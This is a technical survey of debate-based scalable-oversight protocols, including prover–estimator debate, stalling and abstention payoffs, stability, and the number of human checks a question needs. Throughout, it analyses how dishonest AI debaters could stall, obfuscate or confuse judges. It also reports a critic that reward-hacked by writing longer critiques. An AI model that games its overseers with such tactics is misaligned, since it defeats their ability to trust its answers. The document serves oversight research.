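The overseer could declare a draw when time runs out, so that a weak first impression doesn't decide the debate. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater could force a draw with an argument too long or confusing for either side to understand. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and either debater can always force a draw. The table shows one debater's score.

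| | Argues to a verdict | Stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Debater that would win | +1 | 0 |
| Debater that would lose | −1 | 0 |

A debater scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if the debate ends unsettled, so the likely loser always stalls. If stalling always works, true and false answers both score 0, and training does not favour the true ones. If stalling works only 90% of the time, a true answer averages 0.1 points and a false one −0.1. The debaters still have an incentive to be right, but it is a tenth as strong as it would be without stalling.

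The overseer could make a draw worse than a loss, say −1.2 points for each debater when a loss is −1. A debater about to lose would then accept the loss instead of forcing a draw. But if the question is over budget, two honest debaters would each lose 1.2 points for leaving it open. Either could lose 0.2 points less by conceding, even with no reason to think the other side was right. The debaters would also share an interest in avoiding a draw, and debate relies on their interests being opposed. Another option is to count doubt about a claim against the debater that advances it, as in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

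Some training methods have no separate outcome for a draw but can still reward a debater for leaving the judge undecided. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions in front of a weaker judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver earned the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earned the rest. A critic facing a correct solution should earn close to nothing, but it earns half a point if it can confuse the judge into a four–four split.

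In early runs, the critic's critiques became much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour long text. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words and penalized longer ones. With this limit, debate raised accuracy on new problems to a peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training against the judge without a critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers. The judge also stayed reliable for longer. But the limit sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a flaw clearly.

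### Charging for more rounds

Barnes and Christiano tried deducting points for extra rounds, to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question whenever it could choose the next topic. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one is willing, it chooses the next claim to examine. If both are willing, one is selected at random to choose. If neither is, the debate ends.

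Suppose each extra round deducts 0.02 points from a debater's score and winning instead of losing is worth 2 points. A debater that knows where the error is can use 20 extra rounds, lose 0.4 points, and still gain far more by winning. A debater that knows only that there is an error somewhere among a million steps would lose the same 0.4 points for almost no chance of finding it, so it does better to stop, and the obfuscated argument goes unrefuted. Barnes and Christiano say that their rules, including these deductions, do not solve the problem.

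The debaters also have to judge their own chances of winning accurately. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that language models were overconfident, even against copies of themselves, where the true chance is 50%. Two overconfident debaters might both keep spending resources on rounds that help neither.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, charged the judge instead. Human debaters argued about a short story that the judge could not read, apart from the quotations they showed. The judge stated her probability for each answer after every round and chose when to stop. Her score was

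log₂(probability she gave the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times she continued).

A well-calibrated judge who is 70% sure can expect about −0.88 points before the charge, and one who is 80% sure can expect about −0.72. Going from 70% to 80% therefore offsets the charge for about three more rounds. If she expects to learn nothing more, she should stop at once, even if she is only 50% sure.

The researchers deducted points from the judges for longer debates but not from the debaters, because a debater who expected to lose could then lose fewer points by ending the debate sooner, perhaps by arguing badly. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who was assigned the wrong answer half the time. But in a third of their mistakes, the judges had stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds.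 The penalty may have encouraged some of these early stops, but the experiment had no version without it.

A losing debater could still gain by confusing the judge. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for its answer. A debater that raised this probability from 10% to 50% gained 2.3 points, while its opponent lost only about 0.8. Their combined score was −3.5 points when the judge was 90% sure and −2 when she was undecided. The human debaters competed for individual rankings, so they had no reason to maximise the total. Two copies of a model trained on their combined score would do best by leaving the judge undecided.

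### Letting the judge abstain

Because Michael and colleagues let the judge stop at 50%, she could in effect abstain. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* left this option out, mainly to keep the protocol simple. If the judge can abstain unless she is at least 90% sure of an answer, a dishonest debater has to persuade her much more thoroughly than if 51% were enough. An honest debater has to meet the same standard, which may be acceptable if honesty has a built-in advantage in debate. The option to abstain matters less when each answer has low stakes and the overseer cares mostly about average accuracy.

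But the higher standard also makes it easier for a dishonest debater to avoid losing. It now only has to keep the judge less than 90% sure of the right answer, instead of below 50%. If both debaters earn zero when she abstains, the payoffs are the same as for a draw, and stalling is more likely to work. The engineer is less likely to approve flawed code, but training still rewards the debater that kept her from finding the flaw.

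Kovařík and Carey suggest that a judge could ignore suspicious or uninformative debates, or that the debaters could hold a second debate about whether one of them was arguing fairly. They warn that the second debate may sometimes be harder to judge than the first. It would also use part of the judge's budget.

Many recent experiments do not allow a debate to end unresolved. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) told its debaters that they could not concede. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debates in which the judge must decide which answer or claim is correct. By contrast, the adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) can rule for the challenger, rule for the defender, or declare their exchange unresolved.

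AI judges do not always use the option to declare a tie well. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on questions without an agreed answer, such as whether parallel universes exist. The models could call a question debatable when answering it directly, or declare a tie when judging a debate about it. For most kinds of question, including unsolved scientific ones, nearly all the models took sides more often when judging than when answering directly. Changing the debaters had little effect on how often a judge declared a tie, so ties seemed to depend more on the judge than on the arguments. These models are now old, and many of the questions were matters of taste or morality, which more checking would not settle.

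An overseer could also abstain whenever several models disagree, but debate can remove that disagreement. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied models that debated whether programs were correct. Most of their agreement would have formed even if the models had reviewed their verdicts without seeing one another's arguments. Limiting the number of rounds hardly helped, because the second and third rounds accounted for only 7% of the lost disagreement. An overseer who uses disagreement as a warning should therefore record it before the models review their verdicts.

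### Dropping the question

An unresolved debate can also have no effect on any participant's score. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ranked eight models by having them write mathematics questions, answer one another's questions and look for errors in the answers. Other models judged each alleged error, and people judged it when those models disagreed. If the people could not decide within their budget, the researchers left the case out of the ranking.

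Excluding unresolved debates from scoring helps a model that can make its wrong answers hard to settle. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If it makes 20 of its 40 wrong answers too complicated to resolve, its score rises from 60% to 75% (60 of 80), although it answered no more questions correctly.

Marro and colleagues let a critic allege that an answer is obscure, meaning that the judges cannot verify it within their budget because it omits important steps or depends on a computation that would take too long to check. If the judges agree, the answering model loses. This rule discourages deliberate confusion, but a model also loses if its correct argument is too long for the judges or if it admits that it cannot answer. On an over-budget question, a model therefore does no better by being honest than by bluffing and failing, and it wins if the critic accepts the bluff.

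Such questions should seldom enter the ranking, because Marro and colleagues admit a question only if its author's answer survives criticism from every other model. This rule makes sense for comparing models, but it prevents the benchmark from showing whether they recognise a question that is over budget.

Surviving criticism also doesn't prove that an answer is right. The researchers used another model to compare pairs of answers to the same question that no critic had shown to be wrong. It judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) incompatible, meaning at least one answer in each had to be wrong. The share was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5, the weakest model, but at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models.

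### When the claims become unfamiliar

A protocol might also report uncertainty before the debaters reach a stalemate. People may judge most ordinary claims well but make more mistakes on the unusual claims that a long debate can produce. The protocol could compare the claims in a debate with those that people are known to judge reliably, and give no verdict when they differ too much.

A debater might be able to show that a question depends on using a theory outside its tested range, even if nobody can show the judge a better theory. That could give the overseer grounds for an over-budget report that are easier to check than an answer to the question. Similarly, physicists before relativity could have said at which speeds they had tested Newton's laws, even though they did not know what replaces those laws at very high speeds.

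The overseer would have to do without answers that the models may know but cannot justify to her. If too many important questions fall outside the familiar range, the protocol will be of little practical use. The protocol also needs to set a payoff for debates that end without a settled answer. If both debaters earn zero, a debater that is losing an ordinary dispute about a payment function has a reason to steer the debate toward claims that no engineer has ever had to judge.

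## Prover–estimator debate and arguments that neither side can check

In the debates described so far, a debater can refute an obfuscated argument only by finding its error. Prover–estimator debate instead rewards the second model for good estimates of how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares the problem to reviewing a code change that puts all its logic into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, and even its author may not know where they are, but a reviewer can still estimate how likely each part is to be wrong.

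### How the debate descends

The prover answers a yes-or-no question and defends its answer. The estimator only gives probabilities, and the prover chooses which claim to examine next. The technical paper behind the protocol appeared in 2025, and a corrected version followed in July 2026. With the corrected payments, a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true.
2. The estimator gives a probability that it is true. The protocol draws "true" or "false" at random with that probability, and the prover earns a small initial reward if the draw matches its answer.
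3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These can depend on one another, so it can say, for example, that two subclaims are probably true or false together.
5. The protocol draws an answer for each subclaim from these probabilities and combines them by a rule agreed in advance. If the prover said "too low", it earns the combined result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by a stake. If it said "too high", the sign is reversed. If it said "about right", it earns nothing.
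6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 3. At the bottom, the judge decides whether the last claim is true, and her verdict takes the place of the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. If the debate splits claims d times, the initial reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), the stake at the first split is 1/ρ^d, and each later stake is ρ times the one before, up to 1 for the judge's verdict. The number ρ measures how quickly errors in the subclaims can grow into an error in the main claim.

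Suppose the payment software calculates each charge with three separate routines and uses the majority result. The prover truthfully claims that the software charges the right amount for a certain order, and its subclaims are that each routine gets the amount right. The engineer can check one routine by hand. With d = 1 and ρ = 1.5, the initial reward is 0.44 points, the stake at the split is 0.67 and the stake on the engineer's verdict is 1.

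| Estimator's probabilities | Initial reward | At the split | At the verdict | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the charge and for each routine | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 40% for the charge, then 100% for each routine | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 40% for the charge, then 60% for each routine | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

An estimator that starts with 40% saves 0.27 points on the initial reward. It must then either contradict itself at the split or give the routines probabilities that the engineer's check will show are too low. Either way, it loses 0.40 points, because the later stakes are larger. The estimator therefore scores best by giving the true probability from the start.

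### One hidden error among q subclaims

Now suppose the prover lies. It says the 40,000-line change is clean, splits it into 100 parts, and says each part is clean. Exactly one part has a flaw, and neither model knows which. An opponent that had to choose one part to attack would almost certainly miss the flaw.

The estimator can avoid choosing by saying that the main claim is false and that exactly one part is flawed, with a 1/q chance (here 1%) for each part. The prover gets no initial reward, because the random draw always comes out "false". It gets no reward at the split either, because one flawed part makes the whole change flawed, which agrees with the estimator's first answer.

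The prover can then pick a part and say the estimator's 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100, the part is clean and the prover gains 0.01 times the stake. In the remaining case it loses 0.99 times the stake, so on average it gains nothing. If the prover splits the part into another 100 pieces with the same trick, the estimator gives each piece a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, and the most the prover can gain from a clean piece shrinks further.

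Most arguments are less symmetrical, so the estimator needs a general way to find good probabilities. In the proof, it does this by repeated correction, starting with every pattern of true and false subclaims equally likely. If the prover can predict the direction of the errors better than a small tolerance allows, the estimator shifts its probabilities in that direction and tries again. The number of corrections is limited, so the process ends with probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth. These probabilities may still be wrong, but this prover could not exploit the errors.

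This can take a lot of computation. Three subclaims have eight patterns of true and false, while 20 have more than a million. The paper's limit on the size of the estimator's strategy grows as 2^(3q), so its efficiency guarantee applies only when q stays small. In the example with 100 parts, the estimator avoided that computation because it had information that there was exactly one flaw and no evidence that any part was more likely than another to contain it.

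### Stable and fragile arguments

An honest prover also needs an argument that can withstand a hostile estimator. In the corrected version, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the probability of the claim they support is off by at most ρε.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from social science. A claim counts as true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. If 50 out of 99 papers do, a single mistake overturns the conclusion. The estimator can give each of the 50 a separate 1% chance of being the one that fails, which makes the main claim 50% likely to be false, so ρ is 50. If 66 papers support the claim, 17 have to fail together to overturn it. With the same 1% per paper, the estimator can make the main claim at most 3.9% likely to be false, so ρ is just under 4.

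The 2025 preprint defined stability differently. It required the error in the main claim to be smaller than the largest error allowed in a subclaim, and did not account for errors that occur together. Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 summary describes an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should produce about 95% confidence in the main claim. But the subclaims could all fail in the same 10% of cases, which would make the main claim only 90% likely.

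The old definition missed this because it limited each subclaim's probability given the answers to the earlier ones. An estimator that expects the subclaims to fail together breaks that limit, because once the first has failed, it gives the second almost no chance of being true. The old definition therefore excluded such estimators when testing arguments. With 66 supporting papers and an allowed error of 10% in each, the chance of overturning the majority under that definition would be at most about 1 in 5,000. An estimator that groups the failures can raise it to 39%. The corrected definition limits only each subclaim's overall probability and allows any pattern of joint failures, so ρ can't be below 1 for any argument whose conclusion could change.

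The correction also weakens one of the more hopeful results from 2025. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each claim the judge must check. The construction takes a majority vote over the pieces of evidence, as John von Neumann did to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Under the corrected definition, voting doesn't help in the same way. Suppose a conclusion needs ten facts, so ρ is 10. If three pieces of evidence back each fact and the prover lists all 30 as subclaims, ρ rises to 15, because the estimator can claim that two pieces for the same fact are misleading together.

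Even under the old definition, the judge had to know that the evidence was independent, and she can't learn this by checking the pieces one at a time. If one model writes three test suites for the payment software, all three could contain the same mistake about what the software should do.

### What an honest and a dishonest prover can earn

The paper proves one guarantee for honest provers, called completeness, and one limit on dishonest provers, called soundness. Completeness requires that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument is ρ-stable. An honest prover can then expect to earn

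at least 1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever the estimator does and however much computation it uses. If each condition fails on at most a share γ of questions, the guarantee holds on at least 1 − 2γ of them.

For soundness, let a be the share of main questions that the prover answers correctly. Whatever strategy the prover follows, some estimator can keep its average payoff to

at most a/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The overseer can make the margin of error η as small as she likes by allowing the estimator more computation, in proportion to 1/η². A prover that is right on 60% of questions can therefore earn at most about 60% of the reward an honest prover is guaranteed.

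The margin η has to be small compared with the honest prover's guaranteed reward, which shrinks quickly as debates get deeper. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that reward is 1/4,096 of a point. If η is a twentieth of that, 1/η² is about 6.7 billion.

Together, the two results limit how often a fully trained prover can be wrong. Suppose each of the two conditions for completeness fails on at most 1% of questions, η is 1% of the honest reward, and neither model could gain as much as 1% of that reward by changing its strategy. The corrected proof then shows that the prover's error rate is below 5%.

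This result assumes the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then finds a good response to it, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. In training, that means updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. Li and colleagues point out that this is harder to train for than a game in which honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They also note that soundness holds only on average over many questions, so it gives no assurance about any particular code change. Their later protocol removes both limits.

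### A true claim with only fragile arguments

Suppose the prover correctly judges that the 40,000-line change is clean. Its only argument is that all 100 parts are clean, and a flaw in any part would make the conclusion false, so ρ is 100. The overseer has set the rewards for ρ = 4 and a single split, which should guarantee an honest prover 0.0625 points.

The estimator can respond exactly as it did to the hidden error, by saying that the change is flawed and giving each part a 1% chance of being the flawed one. The prover again earns nothing from the initial draw or the split. It picks a part and says "too low", and the engineer confirms that the part is clean, which earns the prover 0.01 points. If the debate splits the part into another 100 pieces before the engineer checks one, the prover earns 0.0001 points, whereas the guarantee for a stable argument of that depth would be about 0.016.

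The estimator can therefore deny a true claim with almost no penalty, so the protocol in effect rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because soundness limits the payoff for false answers even when arguments are fragile. The overseer could set ρ to 100 to accommodate this argument, but the guaranteed reward would fall to a ten-thousandth of a point for one split and a millionth for two.

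The prover has to say whether the main claim is true, so it can't avoid the problem by passing. The reply "about right" refers only to the estimator's probability.

The trainer does get a warning from the prover's average payoff. Soundness can be turned around to give a lower limit on accuracy:

a ≥ (average payoff − η) × ρ^(d+1).

With ρ = 4, one split and η = 0.003, an average payoff of 0.05 means the prover is right on at least 75% of questions. An average of 0.01 guarantees only 11%, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. With an average that low, the trainer knows not to rely on the training, but she can't tell whether the prover was often wrong or its arguments were fragile, or which questions were over budget. She can trust a high payoff only if the estimator is close to its best response, because a poorly trained estimator may let a dishonest prover earn just as much.

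### Adding a pass to the protocol

The published protocol has no option to decline a question. The following unpublished extension illustrates how an overseer might use the soundness limit to set a reward for declining. Suppose the prover can decline a question before the debate starts and collect θR, where R = 1/ρ^(d+1) is the honest reward and θ is between 0 and 1.

If the prover has a probability p of being right on a certain kind of question, soundness limits its average payoff for answering to pR + η. Passing pays more whenever

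p < θ − η/R.

If η is small compared with R, this is close to a confidence threshold of θ. With R = 0.0625, η = 0.003 and θ = 0.75, a pass is worth 0.047 points, and the prover does better by passing when p is below about 70%. A prover that knows the answer and has a stable argument can expect at least 0.0625 points, so it should answer. The theorems don't determine what it should do between these cases.

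The prover with the clean change and the fragile argument would earn 0.01 points by answering against a hostile estimator, so it would pass. Passing is the right outcome for an over-budget question, and the overseer gets it without having to learn whether the change was clean.

This requires the prover to know its own chance of being right, and the estimator to be close to its best response on the questions the prover chooses to answer. An η that is small on average over all questions may not be enough. If the prover answers only a tenth of them, the whole margin could fall on that tenth, making the average there ten times as large. A pass earns 0.047 points whatever the reason for it, so the overseer would still have to guard against lazy passes.

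### Barnes's objections

When Brown-Cohen and Irving posted their summary, Barnes replied that the technical work impressed her but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the claim in the paper's title to avoid obfuscation a bit misleading. She had always considered the problem to be completeness. Overseers can protect themselves by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but they then also lose the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes thought the new protocol did not solve the examples she and Christiano had originally given.

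She saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. The first is that it may seldom arise in practice. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most claims, or debaters may usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought it was easy to find cases where debaters lack such an argument, such as a model that has learned to translate without paired examples, but that these cases might be rare. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

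The other hope is for a protocol that distinguishes arguments in which the debaters could quickly find any flaw from those in which they couldn't. Debaters who understand number theory can quickly check whether a proposed step in a proof is right, but they can't tell which range of numbers contains a factor. A protocol that made this distinction could accept some long and fragile arguments that prover–estimator debate rejects. It would still miss any knowledge that a model can't support with an argument people understand.

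Irving agreed with her assessment. He added that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem. He hoped for more studies with human participants and for datasets designed to test obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted such studies to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

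Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, pressed her on why the result should change so little. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that such arguments need only threaten completeness, so the result should be significant for them. He also wondered whether her concern was that the estimator's strategy would take too much computation to use. To measure how often stable arguments exist, he proposed asking whether a certain textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof shown to the debaters but not the judge. A dishonest debater could describe a different correct proof, so an honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

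Barnes also observed that the 2025 definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. The corrected definition admits such arguments, with ρ equal to the number of steps at each split, but it does not fully answer her objection because the guaranteed reward for them is tiny.

Another reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the estimator also needs to know what the prover knows. He thought this should be possible if the two models are similar and the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or the material it is working from. If the prover is a much stronger model, it may make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. For the code review, the company should therefore not save money by using a smaller model as the estimator.

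A third reader asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as a habit of believing claims with a positive tone. Irving replied that such a bias can lead to wrong answers even if people check every branch of an argument. Some protocols may resist some kinds of bias, but he regarded this as a large open issue.

### Training language models on the protocol

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on the protocol from start to finish. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. They started both the prover and the estimator as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open-weight model, and repeated the experiment with 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions. In place of a human judge, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the final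 claims several times and took a majority vote.

Training ran for up to 100 rounds with the 1B model. The researchers updated the estimator in every round, using the Brier score to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. They updated the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct final answers. They also penalized it for moving far from the original model.

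Neither the prover nor the estimator clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. With the two larger models, the prover's reward stayed near zero. The 8B model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

In a sample debate from the 3B model, the prover's first subclaim did not properly represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it could read the passage. Guan and Hou think these failures reinforced one another. In their account, poorly connected subclaims made the judge's verdicts a noisy guide to the main claim, so the estimator had little to learn from, and the prover then had no consistent errors to exploit.

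Guan and Hou conclude that models trained by small updates may not learn honesty from rewards that favour it in theory, and they call this failure structural, not a result of small models. Their experiment can't establish that. By their schedule, the 1B prover received about 20 updates, with a penalty for changing, so its small change is unsurprising. They also list model size and limited computation among the likely causes. They write in the abstract that models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but in their reported results the prover learned almost nothing.

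The experiment also did not test whether an estimator can keep a prover from benefiting from obfuscation, which is the protocol's main purpose. The debates were shallow, and the researchers built no arguments with hidden errors. They describe two baselines, a single model and an ordinary debate, but report no results for either.

The prover's low reward at least showed that training had failed, as the theory predicts. Guan and Hou suggest fixing the parts one at a time before training the models together again. They would first make sure the judge's verdicts are consistent, then collect subclaims that really support the claims above them, and then train the estimator on those until its probabilities are reliable. They would wait until joint training works before testing it on deep arguments with hidden flaws.

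## How many checks a question needs, and questions no budget can settle

A question can exceed the engineer's budget because it needs more checks than she has time for, or because no debater can work out which check she should make. Theorems about debate measure the number of checks separately from the difficulty of choosing them, and protocols that greatly reduce one often greatly increase the other.

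### Twenty bits out of a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits that always lets a judge reach the right verdict, provided the debater on the right side plays well. The judge can read these bits from the question's input or from what the debaters write. The debate can be any length, because only the bits she reads count.

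The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of a million simple logic gates computes the answer. One debater, the defender, writes down the output of every gate. The other, the challenger, can name one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes 20 bits, and then reads the gate's output and two inputs from the defender's list, which takes three more. After 23 bits she knows whether the gate is wrong. For a circuit of m gates, the total is log₂ m + 3.

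Reaching a verdict in an ordinary debate is itself a computation, so the debaters can debate that computation too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read is at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of the input's size. These are roughly the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge can't do much better than this, because if she reads only ℓ bits, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places in the input where she could look. If the answer depends on all of a million input bits, she must read at least 20 bits.

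The paper estimates that a million-bit input needs around 20 queries, however hard the problem is, but this estimate leaves out the multiplier. If reaching the verdict takes a circuit of a trillion gates, cross-examination needs 43 bits, which is still very few.

The theorem leaves this computation to the debaters and assumes they have unlimited capacity for it. On the hardest problems, the disputed computation has more steps than anyone could write down. The defender states what it looks like halfway through, the challenger says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. A real challenger may know that there is an error without knowing which half it is in, which is the obfuscated argument problem again. Reading a bit is also much easier than judging whether a function handles refunds safely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the number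 of checks changes when debaters have limited computation or when the judge has to consult human judgement.

Their work also suggests why a model may be unable to prove its report that a question exceeds the budget. Mathematicians find it very hard to prove that a task needs a lot of work, even when they are fairly sure that it does. For example, proving that a problem with easily verified solutions needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that every circuit for the problem has at least 8n gates. The best proof so far for any such problem reaches only about 5n.

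### One judgement, if the debaters write everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes a debate in which the honest side can win using only a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The defender writes out every step of its reasoning, including the steps that depend on human judgement. The challenger points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

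A hidden error does not defeat this protocol, because the challenger can go through every step until it finds the error. But the protocol has two demanding conditions: the reasoning must consist of steps that people could in principle check one by one, and the debaters must correctly predict what people would say about each one.

Suppose the argument that the 40,000-line change is clean splits into 100 parts, each part into 100 smaller ones, and each of those into 100 again. That makes a million small claims, such as "this function never writes past the end of its buffer." The engineer checks only one of them, but each debater has to work through them all, which costs $10,000 at a cent per claim. With five levels instead of three, it would cost each debater $100 million.

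People also disagree about many judgements, so the paper has a version in which the defender predicts how they would vote. In its example, a model reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the challenger disputes this, human raters vote, and the defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

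Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. The paper measures this with a number K. If every prediction is off by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer is off by at most K times that amount. An average over many survey answers has a low K. The question of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd has a high K, because one mistake reverses the result. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². The published protocol also has very large constants. Even with K = 1, it tests the disputed prediction to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million votes. A practical version would have to accept much less precision.

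### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Li and colleagues look for a way to avoid working through the whole tree of claims. They show that ρ, the measure of error growth in prover–estimator debate, equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity computer scientists already used to study how many questions a randomised checker must ask. Anyone can calculate ρ from the structure of an argument without judging any of the claims.

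In their example, a claim needs the support of most of 99 published papers. A set of papers is a sensitive block if the defender being wrong about all of them would flip the conclusion. If 66 papers support the claim, the smallest sensitive blocks contain 17 of them. If only 50 do, each supporting paper is a sensitive block by itself.

The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight the sensitive blocks can have if each weight is zero or more and the blocks containing any one paper have a total weight of at most 1.

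- With 50 supporting papers, each single-paper block can have a weight of 1, so the total is 50.
- With 66 supporting papers, a block uses up its weight 17 times, once for each paper in it. The 66 papers allow a total of 66, so the blocks' weights add up to at most 66/17, or about 3.9. With exactly two thirds of a very large number of papers, the limit is 4.

We can also get this number by assigning each paper a checking weight, so that the weights in every sensitive block total at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and the sum is again 66/17. The two calculations always agree, by a standard theorem of linear programming. The weights determine how often the challenger should examine each paper.

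This measure also explains why the engineer can confirm a flaw in a minute but cannot confirm that the change is clean. The claim "All 100 parts are clean" has a sensitivity of 100. The claim "Part 37 has a flaw and the others are clean" has a sensitivity of only 1, because the change is still flawed unless the defender is wrong about part 37.

### Catching a lie without knowing where it is

The protocol that Li and colleagues propose goes as follows:

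1. The defender answers the question.
2. It splits the claim into subclaims and answers each of them. If those answers do not add up to the answer it is defending, it loses.
3. The challenger calculates the fractional block sensitivity of this step. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, the challenger objects that the argument is too sensitive, and the defender loses.
4. Otherwise the challenger picks one subclaim at random, in proportion to the checking weights, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim.
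5. After d splits, the judge checks the last claim. The defender wins if its answer matches hers.

Suppose the defender's answer is wrong, and consider all the subclaims that it answered wrongly. Correcting them would change the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block, and their checking weights add up to at least 1. All the checking weights together add up to at most ρ. The challenger's random pick therefore lands on a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. If it does, the defender has another wrong answer to defend, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. After d splits, the judge finds a wrong answer with a probability of at least

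ρ^(−d).

The challenger never has to know which subclaims are wrong, so the defender gains nothing by hiding an error where neither of them can find it.

With ρ = 4 and three splits, a liar loses a single debate with probability at least 1/64. That is a weak deterrent, so the overseer has to repeat the debate. An honest defender with a stable enough argument wins every time, so the overseer can reject an answer after one loss. With 147 repetitions, she catches a liar at least 90% of the time.

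The defender's work is also manageable. With 99 subclaims at each split, the whole tree would end in 970,299 claims, but the defender answers only 297 claims in one debate. It must answer those correctly without writing out everything beneath them.

### An exact meaning for "over budget"

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, a checker that is wrong with a probability of at most ε needs at least

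(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

human judgements. The table compares this minimum, for ε = 0.1, with the number of repeated debates that is enough to catch a liar 90% of the time. Each debate uses one judgement.

| Splits | ρ = 4: minimum | ρ = 4: enough | ρ = 50: minimum | ρ = 50: enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 | 9 | 40 | 114 |
| 2 | about 13 | 36 | 2,000 | about 5,800 |
| 3 | about 51 | 147 | 100,000 | about 288,000 |

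The proof compares two worlds. In one, the defender's claim is true. In the other, the correct answers to one sensitive block of bottom-level claims are reversed, which makes the main claim false. There are many such blocks, so for at least one of them, a checker with m judgements has at most an m/ρ^d chance of examining any of its claims. If the checker misses that block, it can't tell the two worlds apart. But a checker that is right 90% of the time in both worlds must accept the claim at least 80 percentage points more often in the first, so m/ρ^d must be at least 0.8.

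This gives "over budget" a precise meaning for a particular argument. Suppose the engineer can judge 50 small claims in her hour and accepts a 10% risk of error. An argument with ρ = 4 and two splits is within her budget, because 36 judgements are enough. With three splits, it is over budget, because she would need at least 52.

The minimum includes the judgements made by both the judge and an honest challenger. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this minimum because the engineer makes only one judgement, but the challenger may have to predict a million. If the engineer has a second model that predicts her judgements reliably and with little compute, those predictions add to her budget.

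The bound also assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the debaters can ask for a verdict but can't inspect how the judge reaches it. When a program decides the bottom-level claims and everyone has its code, other proof techniques can need far fewer checks. The bottom-level questions also have to be different from one another. If all 100 parts of the change are safe as long as one shared routine is safe, checking that routine once is enough.

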